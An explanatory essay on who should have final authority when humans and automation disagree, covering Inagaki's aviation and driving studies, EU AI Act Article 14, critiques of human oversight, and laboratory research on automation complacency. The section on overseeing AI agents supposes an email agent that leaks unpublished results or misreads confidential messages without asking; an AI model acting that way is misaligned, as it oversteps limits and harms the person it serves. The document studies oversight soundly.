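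The choice between hard and soft protection depends on who is right when the driver and the computer disagree, not on who is right more often overall. Suppose the computer is right in 90 of every 100 interventions, and drivers always override it in the 10 where it is wrong. If they also override it in a fifth of the other 90, there are 28 disputes, and the driver is right in only 10. If both sides' mistakes do equal harm, the computer should prevail. But if drivers override it in only 5 per cent of those 90, they are right in 10 of about 14 disputes and should prevail, although the computer is as accurate as before. The answer also depends on how much harm each side's mistakes do. A blocked lane change is trivial unless the driver is swerving around a pedestrian.

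In a driving simulator study by Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, drivers accepted automatic braking well but did not fully accept hard protection against lane changes, even though it prevented more accidents than a warning. The computer made no errors, so false alarms can't explain their reluctance. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people will let a machine do what they have failed to do, but resent one that forbids what they want to do. They favour soft protection as a compromise, which gives up some safety but is less likely to make drivers resent the system.

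### Aborting a take-off

Inagaki had already studied a decision that even a professional may make too slowly. If an engine fails during the take-off run, the pilot must either abort or continue into the air. The pilot should abort if the aircraft is below a speed called V1, and otherwise take off and then make an emergency landing. The crew works out V1 for each take-off from factors such as the aircraft's weight and the length of the runway.

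The rule is simple, but the pilot may have only one or two seconds to recognize the alert, understand it, decide, and begin to pull back the throttles. The alert may be false. A burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms, and the pilot may be unable to tell whether the engine has failed. The pilot must also respond to the words "engine failure" in opposite ways before and after V1, and so has to interpret them while the aircraft is still accelerating.

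Inagaki compared the expected losses once an alert has sounded, allowing for false alerts, misunderstanding and hesitation. He proved that, under the assumptions of the model, neither the pilot nor the computer should always decide. The pilot should have authority when the speed is far below V1. The computer should have it when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot might hesitate because the state of the engine is unclear. Between those speeds, the answer depends on the circumstances.

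A simplified version shows why speed matters. Suppose the computer aborts at every alert before V1, while the pilot always decides correctly but sometimes hesitates and aborts too late. Let q be the chance that the alert is false, b the harm of a needless abort, h the chance that the pilot aborts too late, and L the harm of a late abort. The computer's expected harm is q × b and the pilot's is h × L. The table uses invented figures and assumes that one alert in five is false.

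| | Far below V1 | Almost at V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm of a needless abort (b) | 1 | 5 |
| Chance that the pilot aborts too late (h) | 1% | 10% |
| Harm of a late abort (L) | 5 | 100 |
| Expected loss if the computer decides | 0.2 | 1 |
| Expected loss if the pilot decides | 0.05 | 10 |

Near V1, the pilot would do better than the computer only if he or she aborted late in fewer than 1 alert in 100, even though the computer is wrong about every false alert and the pilot, given enough time, is never wrong.

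A designer who wants to leave the pilot in charge can try to make the decision easier instead. In an experiment, Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999), *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*, found that a display reading "Go" or "Abort" worked better than a conventional engine-failure message. With such a display, the pilot keeps formal authority, but the computer does much of the interpretation. According to Inagaki, further experiments by the three found that better displays alone did not make decisions as accurate as they could be when pilot and computer traded authority.

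Time matters in slower emergencies as well. Inagaki describes a computer simulation that compared levels 5, 6 and 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale during the procedure for a ruptured steam-generator tube in a nuclear power station. Level 6, where the machine acts unless the operator vetoes it in time, finished the sequence soonest on average. Level 7, where it acts and then reports, put the least mental load on the operator. Level 5, where it waits for the operator's approval, was best on neither measure. The operators were simulated, so the result is weak evidence of how real operators would behave with a veto.

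### Limits and rescues on real aircraft

Aircraft designers have already had to decide whether the pilot or the automation has the last word, and they have chosen differently. The main arrangements also differ in which mistakes they leave uncorrected.

| Arrangement | Who prevails | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Hard flight limits (Airbus A320) | The computer, unless the crew turns off certain flight computers | Manoeuvres beyond the limit that would have saved the aircraft |
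| Soft flight limits (MD-11, Boeing 777) | The pilot, by overriding the limit | Protection from a pilot who overrides the limit by mistake |
| Ground-proximity warning on airliners | The pilot | Rescue of a crew that responds wrongly or not at all |
| Automatic ground-collision avoidance on combat aircraft | The pilot, or the computer if the pilot does not respond | Some of the pilot's control when the computer misjudges the danger |

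The Airbus approach suits a pilot who has to react violently and has no time to judge how much the aircraft can take. The pilot can pull the control all the way back and rely on the computer to stay within the limit. The Boeing approach lets the pilot risk damaging the aircraft to miss a hill, a choice no designer can make in advance. To choose between the two on safety grounds, a designer would need to know how often pilots who exceed a limit are right to do so, and such events are too rare for anyone to know that with much confidence.

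The value of a soft limit also depends on how well the pilot understands how to override it. In 1994 an Airbus A300-600 crashed at Nagoya in Japan, killing 264 people. The FAA's *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996) lists conflicting actions by the crew and the autopilot among the contributing factors. According to Inagaki, the pilot had accidentally commanded the autopilot to abandon the landing, decided to land anyway, and pushed the nose down without following the procedure to cancel the command. The crew had the right to overrule the autopilot, but it treated the pilot's force as a disturbance and countered it.

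Automatic ground-collision avoidance assigns authority according to how the pilot behaves. Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines*, describes how the system warns the pilot of a combat aircraft to pull up. If the pilot manoeuvres aggressively, the computer does not intervene. If the pilot does not respond, the computer takes control and flies the escape. This lets an alert pilot keep the last word, and takes from an unconscious or distracted pilot only authority they were not using. The hard case is a pilot who has seen the ground, judges the clearance sufficient and deliberately does nothing, because the system can treat that decision as a failure to respond.

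Airliners have no automatic rescue from an impending collision with the ground. Their enhanced ground-proximity system gives its most urgent warning about 20 to 30 seconds before a possible impact and leaves the manoeuvre to the crew. Inagaki argues that whether the human or the automation should have authority depends on how much time there is and how well trained the operator is. A car may give its driver only a few seconds' warning, and the driver may have had little training. Both factors make the case for automatic action stronger in cars than in airliners, although the principle of human authority took shape in aviation.

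Giving people the last word can fail even when they are professionals. In 2002, two airliners collided over southern Germany after their collision-avoidance systems had coordinated an escape. One crew descended as advised, but the other also descended, although it had been advised to climb. A pilot who overrules this kind of advice disrupts a plan that the other aircraft is following, so the override can be dangerous even when it looks sensible from one cockpit.

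In the other accident, near Cali in Colombia in 1995, the crew of a Boeing 757 pulled up and applied full thrust as soon as they received a ground-proximity warning. They had forgotten that the speed brakes were still extended from the descent, and the aircraft hit a mountain. Inagaki argues that the automation could have retracted the brakes, since it is almost impossible to imagine a pilot wanting full thrust and speed brakes together. Retracting them would have been consistent with the pilot's latest intention.

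Inagaki concludes from this that a machine may act without a command in an emergency if the operator approved that kind of action beforehand, a principle that a supporter of human authority might accept. He also proposes an extra level of automation, 6.5, at which the machine announces an action and then immediately carries it out. The operator has no time to veto the action, but does not have to work out why the aircraft has started to move.

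### What Article 14 requires

The European Union has written a version of the case for human authority into law. Article 14 of its AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists sorting job applicants' CVs, scoring exams and deciding who can obtain a loan among the high-risk uses. According to *EU AI Act human oversight*, Article 14 requires that the people assigned to oversee such a system can properly understand its capacities and limitations and monitor its operation. The *EU AI Act Implementation Guide* quotes the other four requirements: that they can stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system.

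The clause on automation bias is the least demanding. It requires that overseers can "remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely too much on the output, but someone can be fully aware of this tendency and still give in to it. An inspector can also test little beyond whether somebody told the overseer about the problem.

The power to override is much firmer. In any particular situation, the overseer must be able to decide not to use the system, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. An overseer can disregard a recommendation at any time before acting on it, but can reverse one only if someone can undo its effects. An employer can reconsider a rejected applicant while the post is still open, but not once somebody else has started the job. A strict reading of the clause would also rule out hard protection in a high-risk system. But the Act requires these abilities only as far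 as is appropriate and proportionate, which leaves some room for Inagaki's exceptions.

The Act calls for a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state, but some processes have no safe state to halt in. A pilot should stop if an engine fails before V1 but continue the takeoff if it fails after. A designer who takes the clause seriously has to work out what happens to a half-finished task as well as provide a button.

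None of these clauses requires anyone to approve each decision or sets a standard for how many errors an overseer must catch. The exception concerns systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. *Article 14* prohibits anyone from acting on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Article 26 requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to ensure that its overseers have competence, training, authority and support.

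These duties do not apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products such as medical devices and toys, it is now 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the new dates cover Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which includes Article 14 in Section 2.

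### Whether people can do what such rules assume

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argued in 2022 that policies requiring human oversight have a basic flaw. They rely on people to notice when an algorithm is wrong and overrule it at the right times, which people are mostly unable to do. Green also thinks the policies do harm, because a nominal safeguard makes it easier for an agency to justify using a faulty system and then blame the overseer. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies this criticism to the AI Act. It takes up Green's alternative, institutional oversight, which requires an institution to justify and evaluate a system before submitting it for democratic review and approval.

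A defender of Article 14 can reply that it does more than presume an ability to oversee, since it requires designers to make oversight possible and Article 26 requires employers to train the overseers. The Straits Times column cites airlines, which have learned to train pilots in how automation can fail and to have them occasionally fly by hand. This reply is fair for occupations with simulators, long training and clear feedback, but it is less convincing for a recruiter checking a ranked list of applicants, because the recruiter may never learn which rejected applicants would have done the job well.

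Another reply is that unreliable oversight can still be useful. A reviewer who catches half of a system's errors halves the harm if nothing else changes. Green argues that adding a reviewer may change other things. If it persuades agencies to use the system three times as often, one and a half times as many errors will get through as with no reviewer. Whether agencies behave like this is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies between agencies.

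Institutional oversight also depends on human judgement, but a committee reviewing a system before its adoption has more time and evidence than an individual overseer, who has a few minutes to judge one case. The committee can take months, examine error rates over thousands of cases and ask for evidence that the overseers catch mistakes. However, it cannot notice when something is odd about a particular case once the system is in use, so Green's proposal for institutional oversight works better as a condition for relying on individual overseers than as a substitute for them.

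### Oversight before an AI agent acts

Baum and colleagues take the argument about timing further, maintaining that people must oversee AI agents largely in advance because oversight cannot work well while the agent is acting. Their example is an agent that handles a research group leader's correspondence. It sorts messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings and declines minor requests, dealing with dozens of items an hour. If she spent two minutes checking each of 40 items, she would need 80 minutes for every hour the agent worked, and might as well answer the messages herself. If she instead looks over a weekly summary and the agent has been revealing unpublished results, she will find out only after it has done so many times.

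They propose that she write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts, setting out rules, constraints, values and the conditions under which the agent must stop and ask her. The agent works within this agenda. Afterwards she inspects its logs and the reasons it gave, and revises the agenda for the next round. In terms of Sheridan's five functions, most of her effort moves from monitoring to planning and teaching beforehand and learning afterwards. She can still intervene, but the agenda determines when the agent asks her to.

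The agenda has to cover more than immediate instructions. Baum and colleagues distinguish the immediate reasons for an action, such as sending a particular draft, from the broader plans and commitments behind it, such as keeping the trust of collaborators. A self-driving car might brake and merge faultlessly yet fail to put safety ahead of speed as its passenger wishes. A human secretary picks up such priorities through training and conversation, but an AI agent may not, so the person has to spell them out.

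This account also offers an answer to Billings's premise about responsibility. Baum and colleagues hold that the research leader must answer for what the agent does, even if she was not at fault, because she had the opportunity to take precautions. Her authority lies mainly in setting the terms, so she can be responsible for an action she never had a chance to veto. Whether that is fair depends on how much she could do to take precautions. She could do more if she chose and tested the agent's rules than if her employer gave her an agent with the rules already fixed.

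The proposal is a philosophical account, and Baum and colleagues report no test of it. Its main difficulty is that the person writing the agenda cannot foresee everything, a problem Billings also raised about designers. Revising the agenda after each round helps with small, repeated mistakes but comes too late for a single irreversible one. The conditions for stopping and asking also work only if something detects that the agent has met them. If the agent misreads a confidential message as routine, it will not ask, and nothing will prompt the research leader to look.

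## Laboratory experiments on missed automation failures

Psychologists can test whether people check an automated system when nothing prompts them to. They have someone monitor the system, make it fail without an alarm, and count how many failures the person catches. Many of these experiments use the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a simplified flight simulation that NASA researchers wrote for an ordinary computer. It gives the person the same three tasks as the operator at the console, using a joystick, fuel pumps and four gauges.

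### The 1993 experiment

Most later work builds on an experiment reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). The computer monitored the gauges while the participant operated the joystick and the pumps. An earlier technical report, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), describes the set-up.

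Sixteen times in every 10-minute block, one of the four pointers moved off centre. If the computer detected the fault, a red light came on and the pointer returned to centre within four seconds. If the computer missed it, the failure was silent and the green "OK" light misleadingly stayed on. The participant then had ten seconds to notice and press the right key before the fault cleared by itself.

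The 24 participants, aged 19 to 43, each completed 12 blocks over four sessions. In the constant condition, the computer caught 87.5 per cent of faults (14 out of 16) in every block for half of the participants and 56.25 per cent (9 out of 16) for the others. In the variable condition, it switched between these two rates every ten minutes. The researchers told everyone to concentrate on the joystick and the pumps, but also said that the automation was not completely reliable and that participants had to catch any faults it missed.

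Parasuraman and colleagues expected people to monitor automation less well when its reliability stayed constant. They drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer's argument that people who always encounter a device in the same way form a view of it early and stop questioning it. Automation whose reliability varies should prevent this.

People caught about 33 per cent of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant, compared with 82 per cent when it varied. The difference was not statistically significant in the first ten-minute block, but it was in all 11 later blocks. When 16 other people had only the gauges to watch, they caught nearly every failure, whether or not the reliability varied.

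Some simpler explanations for the difference between the groups don't fit the results. Both groups had caught most faults when they did the gauge task by hand, and they were equally fast when they responded to a failure. The variable group also didn't gain its advantage by neglecting the joystick or the pumps.

More surprisingly, the level of reliability made no detectable difference within the constant condition. People whose computer missed seven faults in every block monitored it about as poorly as those whose computer missed two. The subgroups were small, so a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed. In another 1993 experiment, May and colleagues did find that people caught more failures when reliability was lower, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand.

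One reason may be that participants got feedback only when they caught a failure. A fault they missed cleared after ten seconds, so someone who seldom looked at the gauges would see few failures and could easily conclude that the computer was doing well.

Poor monitoring also did little visible harm as long as the computer was reliable. The table applies the two average detection rates to each level of reliability.

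| Faults the computer corrects, out of 16 | Faults left to the person | Share of all faults corrected if the person catches 33% | Share corrected if the person catches 82% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 2 | 92% | 98% |
| 9 | 7 | 71% | 92% |

An inattentive operator with more reliable automation does as well overall as an alert operator with less reliable automation. An employer who looked only at total results could not tell them apart until the automation failed. Parasuraman and colleagues simulated such a failure by shutting off the automation for the last 20 minutes of the final session, which left participants to handle all 16 faults in each block themselves. Participants used to automation of constant reliability improved, but they did not reach the level of those used to variable reliability.

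Participants in this experiment could correct faults the computer missed, but they could not override it. The computer disabled their keys while it was correcting a fault, and they could not switch it off and take over the gauges themselves. The 33 per cent figure therefore measures how well people act as a backup, and someone with full power to override might watch differently. Participants also faced no penalty for missing a fault, and their instructions put the other two tasks first.

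### Rarer failures

Most systems that people supervise at work are much more reliable than one that misses at least one fault in eight. Molloy and Parasuraman therefore ran an experiment in 1996 in which the automation failed only once in a 30-minute session. About half of the people who had all three tasks caught the failure, while most people caught it when the gauges were their only task. They were also less likely to catch it in the last ten minutes than in the first ten. Their trust may have grown, or this may have been the ordinary vigilance decrement. The two explanations can't be distinguished because each person saw only one failure.

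Bagheri and Jamieson repeated the 1993 experiment in 2004 and again found that people missed more failures when the automation's reliability was constant and high. Participants' monitoring looked less complacent when compared with an ideal sampler's. Their companion study suggested that people are more prone to complacency when nobody explains why the automation behaves as it does.

Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, found little evidence for their prediction that people with a computer aid would come to depend on it. Forty students spent two hours at a simulated radar console, watching 16 aircraft on two flight paths for pairs at the same altitude on the same path. Half of the students had an aid that pointed out 22 of the 24 such pairs, missing one early in the session and one near the end. These 20 students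 caught the missed pairs in 35 of 40 cases, and the 20 without an aid caught the same pairs in 36 of 40.

Both groups became equally bored, with ratings rising from about 3 to about 6 on a nine-point scale, and both said they had become less attentive. All the misses in each group came in the last half hour. The late pair scored 15 out of 20 with the aid and 16 out of 20 without it. With groups of 20, the aid could have lowered detection by as much as 30 percentage points without the experiment showing it, but a gap like the 49 points in the 1993 experiment is unlikely.

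The details of the two experiments partly reconcile their results. The students had no joystick or pumps to distract them, so they were closer to the people in 1993 who watched only the gauges and did well. Thackray and Touchstone had also told the aided students that backing up the computer was an important part of their job, and suspected that this had kept the students motivated.

The time limits also differed. Students had 90 seconds to find each pair, and those with the aid took an average of 28 seconds to find the first one it missed, twice as long as those without it. Under a ten-second limit, many of those slow detections would have counted as misses. By the end of the session, the gap had narrowed to 26 seconds with the aid and 24 without, mainly because the unaided students had slowed down. Seeing the aid fail once may also have given the aided students a reason to keep looking.

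Dick de Waard and colleagues (1999) tested 20 drivers in a simulator of an automated highway, where the car kept its own speed in a close column of vehicles but drivers could take back control. In one test the system failed, and drivers had to control the speed themselves to avoid ending up 10 centimetres behind the car in front, but only half of them did.

This is closer to a real override than anything in the flight simulation, and it suggests that noticing a failure does not always lead people to intervene. The drivers rated the emergency as riskier than any other condition, so some of those who did nothing had probably realized that the gap was dangerous, at least afterwards. They may have expected the system to recover or been unsure whether to interfere. With only 20 drivers, the true share who would take over could be from about 30 to 70 per cent. De Waard and colleagues concluded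 that designers who expect drivers to take back control should not give them a passive role, and should make failures obvious.

### Professionals, practice and training

Most participants in these experiments are students and other novices, but the evidence on professionals gives little reason to think that experience makes people watch better. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots had to deal with ice on the wings or the tail. One display showed where the ice was, and another also recommended what to do. Both displays helped when they were right, but when they were wrong the pilots did worse than with no display, mainly because they followed the advice even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. The display that recommended an action did more harm than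 the one that only located the ice.

In 2005, Metzger and Parasuraman found a similar problem among experienced air traffic controllers. An aid for detecting conflicts between aircraft improved their performance while it worked, but when it missed a conflict, they were less likely to detect it than controllers doing the job by hand.

More practice with the automation does not seem to solve the problem either. Singh, Tiwari and Singh gave 120 people who were not pilots either 30 or 60 minutes of training with an automated flight simulation. They still became more complacent when the automation's reliability was high and constant. An hour is very short compared with a controller's career, but practice with automation that works may mainly teach people that it works, so a longer career could make them more complacent.

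Training that includes failures is more promising. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 engineering students on the life-support simulation and its diagnostic aid. They warned all the students that the aid could be wrong, but only some encountered wrong diagnoses during training. Those students later checked more of the readings needed to verify the aid's advice, though still not all of them. A warning alone was evidently less effective than a warning combined with experience of a failure, so the clause in the EU's AI Act that asks overseers to remain aware of automation bias may not do much by itself.

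Manzey and colleagues followed up this result with a second experiment on how bias develops over time. They found that a failure of the aid affects people more than a stretch of good advice. If so, trainers may need only a few failures to change how people check. But the experiments lasted hours, and a supervisor might go months between training and the first real failure.

It is also unclear how far such training would carry over to other kinds of failure. A student who has met a wrong diagnosis knows to check diagnoses, but has learned little about an alarm that fails to sound or a sensor that sticks. The share of people who followed a wrong diagnosis varied widely even between similar experiments, at 21 per cent in the study with failure training and 75 per cent in the one by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey. Neither study had more than a few dozen participants, so these figures are a poor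 guide to how often trained operators would make the same mistake.

Another remedy is to return the task to the operator now and then, which researchers have tested with the same flight simulation.

### Attention moved to other work

The best-developed explanation of these results comes from Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review. On their account, complacency is a way of dividing attention. A person with several tasks has to neglect something, so she moves attention from the task a seemingly reliable machine is handling to the tasks that will go wrong without her. Usually nothing bad happens, which encourages her to check the machine even less. When she notices a failure, she starts checking again. How complacent people become depends on the individual, the workload, and how reliable and consistent the machine is.

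The account also applies to automation bias. Someone who accepts a diagnosis without opening the readings behind it has withdrawn attention, much like someone who stops looking at a gauge. Manzey and colleagues report that in the life-support experiments, most people who followed a wrong diagnosis had not checked it properly.

The main evidence for this account is the effect of competing tasks. In a 1993 experiment, people monitoring the same gauges with the same automation performed poorly when they had two other tasks and excellently when they had none. The account also fits the finding that automation's failures affect people more than its successes do.

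The 1993 data are a problem for the explanation that people in the constant condition moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick and the pumps. That should have made them better at those two tasks than people in the variable condition, but it did not. The extra attention may have been too small to improve their scores, or they may already have been doing about as well as they could. Possibly, though, the attention they withdrew from the gauges did not go into any other task.

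People can look at information without taking it in. In 1997, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman moved the gauges to the centre of the screen, where participants could hardly avoid seeing them, but participants still missed failures when reliability was constant. Manzey and colleagues found a similar effect in their second experiment. Among the people who followed a wrong diagnosis, some had not called up the information that contradicted it, some had called it up and discounted it, and others seemed to look at it without taking it in. Making checking easier helps people who would not otherwise look, but does little for those who do not take in the correct reading when it is on the screen.

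*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* offers another explanation. It argues that researchers know a good deal about when complacency occurs and how to prevent it, but lack a strong psychological theory of why it occurs. Its simulated neural network reproduces the main laboratory results, including the benefit of variable reliability. Such networks learn from repetition, which suggests that people could stop responding to the gauges out of habit, without deciding that the gauges deserve less attention. The two accounts imply different remedies. If people are deciding what to prioritize, better information about the machine's failure rate should change their decision, whereas a habit would need practice to break.

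### Whether complacency is only a label

Some researchers object to the concept of complacency itself. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, use it as their main example of a "folk model", an everyday idea that passes for a scientific one. They argue that folk models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts, that no result could prove them false, and that people stretch them to cover situations the models were never meant to explain.

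If an investigator says that a pilot missed a warning because she was complacent, and the only evidence of her complacency is that she missed the warning, the explanation is circular. Some of the experimental literature invites this criticism. Singh and colleagues define automation-induced complacency as an inability to detect an automation malfunction, so every missed malfunction counts as complacency, whatever its cause. Even Parasuraman and colleagues admitted that the term "remains poorly defined". They noted that NASA's incident-reporting system defined it as a kind of "self-satisfaction", a state of mind that cannot be determined from flight-recorder data.

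Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 by defending the related ideas of situation awareness, mental workload and trust, which Dekker and his co-authors had also attacked. They argued that researchers can measure each of these through behaviour, physiology and people's own reports, and that each is distinct from performance. For example, a pilot can have excellent awareness of the situation and still press the wrong button. Bahner's score for checking diagnoses is also distinct from performance, because it does not depend on whether the diagnosis was right.

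That answers the charge of circularity for experiments that measure checking directly. It is a weaker answer for the 1993 experiment, which counted only missed failures and inferred complacency from them. That experiment is still not circular, because it compared groups, and something about constant reliability made people miss more failures.

Dekker and Hollnagel's charge that the idea of complacency cannot be proved false is harder to judge. Thackray and Touchstone made a definite prediction from the idea and reported that the prediction had failed, so specific claims about complacency can be wrong. But they then suggested that their students had been unusually motivated, which left the general idea intact. Dekker and Hollnagel could fairly cite this as an example. A defender would answer that scientists do the same with most theories after one bad result, and that later experiments did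 test the rival explanation, competition between tasks.

Some evidence also suggests that states of mind such as trust predict behaviour poorly. In a US Army study of aviation tasks, neither people's general trust in automation nor their trust at the time predicted how much they used it. Their use depended more on the task, and they delegated the joystick and fuel tasks most readily. Bailey and Scerbo, however, found in 2007 that people who trusted automation more monitored it less effectively.

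Dekker and Hollnagel propose that researchers pay less attention to uncertain states of mind and more to characteristics of performance. Manzey's group measures complacency by performance, such as an operator opening two of the four readings, so the two sides are closer than their argument suggests. "Complacency" is useful shorthand for checking less than a stated benchmark requires, but as an explanation for an accident it adds almost nothing to the fact that the operator did not look.

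### Whether more automation makes failures worse

All these experiments compare people watching machines that do similar amounts of work. A designer also needs to know what happens when the machine does more of the job. To find out, Linda Onnasch and colleagues (2014) examined 18 experiments that had each compared at least two systems. Within each experiment, they ranked the systems by "degree of automation", which is higher if a system does more of the work at a given stage or also covers later stages, for instance by recommending an action as well as diagnosing a fault.

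They then used Kendall's tau to measure how closely each result followed the ranking. Tau is 1 if the result always rises with more automation, −1 if it always falls, and 0 if there is no pattern. The table gives the averages.

| What the experiments measured | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|
| Performance on the main task while the automation worked | 0.51 |
| Performance on other tasks while the automation worked | 0.29 |
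| Workload | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |
| Performance on the main task by hand after a breakdown | −0.34 |

More automation therefore improved routine performance but made performance worse when the automation failed. All the results in the table except the one for workload were statistically significant, in tests that looked only for effects in the predicted direction. Onnasch and colleagues call this pattern the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall farther. The harm seemed most likely to appear when the machine went beyond helping people understand a situation and began choosing what to do about it. This would place the start of the harm between levels 3 and 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the machine begins to recommend a single option.

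The evidence for the harmful half of the pattern is thinner than the total of 18 experiments suggests, because only nine of them measured manual performance after a breakdown. Kendall's tau also measures how consistently results got worse, but not by how much. A complete breakdown is usually obvious, so someone who performs badly after one may have lost skill or lost track of the situation, as Bainbridge feared, without having been slow to notice the breakdown.

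The first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, one of the 18, shows that these problems can occur separately. In the life-support simulation, 56 engineering students either worked by hand or used one of three aids. One aid diagnosed faults, another also listed the right actions, and the third carried out the whole repair once the student approved. Only the students with the most automated aid had trouble going back to manual control. But students in all three aid groups, including those who had to approve the repair, failed to check diagnoses properly, and the amount of automation made no clear difference to that.

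An earlier study with a similar simulation suggests the opposite. Lorenz and colleagues (2002) compared an aid that only recommended repairs with one that carried them out unless the operator vetoed them. Operators with the veto spent more time cross-checking the diagnosis and did better when the automation later failed completely. Knowing that the machine could act by itself may have made them more careful. Manzey and colleagues warn against reading much into this result, because only the veto aid had a fixed time limit and practice had strong effects.

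A newer meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025), pooled studies of drivers' workload, where they look and what else they do while the car partly drives itself. Some of the studies found that partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable workload, while others found that workload was much the same as in manual driving. Only some found a marked increase in glances away from the road. These measures are relevant to whether drivers keep watching, but do not measure how many would catch a failure.

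### The challenge from nuclear control rooms

Most of the experiments behind the lumberjack effect tested novices on simplified tasks, and critics doubt that the results carry over to professionals running a complex plant. Jamieson and Skraaning set out the theoretical case for this doubt in an exchange with David Kaber, another critic of automation levels. They accept that Onnasch and colleagues chose their 18 studies by reasonable criteria, but question how strongly those studies support predictions about complex work. They share the sociologist Charles Perrow's view that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody can predict from their parts. They therefore argue that researchers should study complex systems directly and draw design principles from the results.

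An effect found in students monitoring gauges in a laboratory is a hypothesis about control rooms until somebody tests it in one. This is more persuasive than the stricter claim that results never transfer between systems that work differently. Under that claim, designers could not apply results from one nuclear plant to another that worked differently, and would have to start afresh each time.

The two researchers tried to do so in work published in 2019, testing licensed nuclear operators in a realistic plant simulator with different degrees of automation. They did not find the trade-off that the meta-analysis predicted. Jamieson had earlier worked with Bagheri to replicate the 1993 experiment, so the disagreement is not about whether the laboratory effect is real.

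Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues replied that the study had not properly tested the lumberjack effect. They argued that it did not measure routine performance, so it could not show whether the automation had brought the benefits that are supposed to come with worse performance when automation fails. They also objected to the study's choice of automation and its assessment of situation awareness, and suspected that it had too few participants to detect the effect. They added that some of the operators' own ratings fitted the predicted pattern. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) had already defended the trade-off against Kaber's doubts about its usefulness to designers, arguing that it could be simplified or elaborated to address those doubts.

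The objection about numbers is important, because it is hard to recruit enough licensed operators to detect a moderate effect, and failing to find one in a small sample is weak evidence that it is absent. But the same shortage means that supporters of the lumberjack effect also have little evidence from nuclear control rooms. There are also good reasons why the effect might be weaker there. Nuclear operators have safeguards that a student alone with a joystick and two fuel tanks lacks. They work in crews, so one person can catch what another misses. They follow written procedures that require them to check particular readings, and they train regularly on simulated breakdowns.

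## Experiments that hand tasks back or let the operator reassign them

Psychologists have tested a version of Bainbridge's suggestion that operators get some hands-on control in every shift. They hand an automated task back to the operator for a few minutes, then measure how well she monitors the automation after it resumes. Other researchers let the operator decide when to take over and study when she does. Doing the task by hand and choosing when to do it could each affect how an operator monitors automation she can override at any time.

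### Ten minutes of manual control

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, ran the most direct test of handing a task back. In three 30-minute sessions, participants operated the joystick and the fuel pumps while a computer monitored the engine gauges. As in the 1993 complacency experiment, the computer missed some faults and the participants had to catch them. In the middle of the second session, everyone in one group got the gauges back for 10 minutes. In another group, only people whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard got them back. In the control groups, the computer monitored the gauges throughout.

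The detection rates come from an early account of this work in *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program*, a US Navy report edited by Morrison (1993). The 18 participants were not pilots. In the first 40 minutes, each group caught about 35 per cent of the faults that the computer missed. After the 10 minutes of manual control, the two hand-back groups caught about 62 per cent, significantly more than the control group.

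The improvement faded, most clearly in a version with four sessions. In the first ten minutes after the computer resumed, people who had taken a turn at the gauges caught about 60 per cent of its failures, compared with about 30 per cent for the control group. The gap narrowed over the remaining hour.

Handing the task back only to poor monitors worked about as well as handing it back to everyone, but this is weak evidence about targeting because the two groups had nearly the same treatment. In the four-session version, people got the gauges back if they had caught less than 57 per cent of the failures. The average was around 35 per cent, so most people would have fallen below that standard.

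Experienced pilots responded similarly, though they caught more faults to begin with. In Morrison's report, eight pilots caught about 70 per cent of faults when they did the gauge task by hand and about 55 per cent when they were backing up the computer. Pilots who got the gauges back for ten minutes caught more faults afterwards than pilots who did not.

Parasuraman and his co-workers also tried two hand-backs, half an hour apart, and detection was better after them than before. They concluded that repeated hand-backs could sustain good monitoring over long periods. The test lasted only two hours, so the result is promising for work sessions of a few hours but is little evidence of what would happen over years on the job.

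It isn't clear why handing the task back helps. Monitoring the gauges may remind the operator what a fault looks like, or correct her idea of how many faults the computer misses. It may also break the monotony, or suggest that the experimenter cares about the gauges. The control group had no comparable interruption, so the results fit all of these explanations. The reason matters to designers because, if operators mainly learn how often the computer fails, a regular report of its missed faults might work as well without handing the task back.

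Handing a task back also lowers performance when the person does it less well than the machine. Suppose 16 faults occur every ten minutes and the operator catches 75 per cent of them by hand, roughly the rate in the 1993 experiment. The table combines these assumptions with the detection rates above and the two levels of computer reliability from 1993.

| Faults the computer corrects, out of 16 | All faults corrected before the hand-back | During the hand-back | After the hand-back |
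|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14.7 | 12 | 15.2 |
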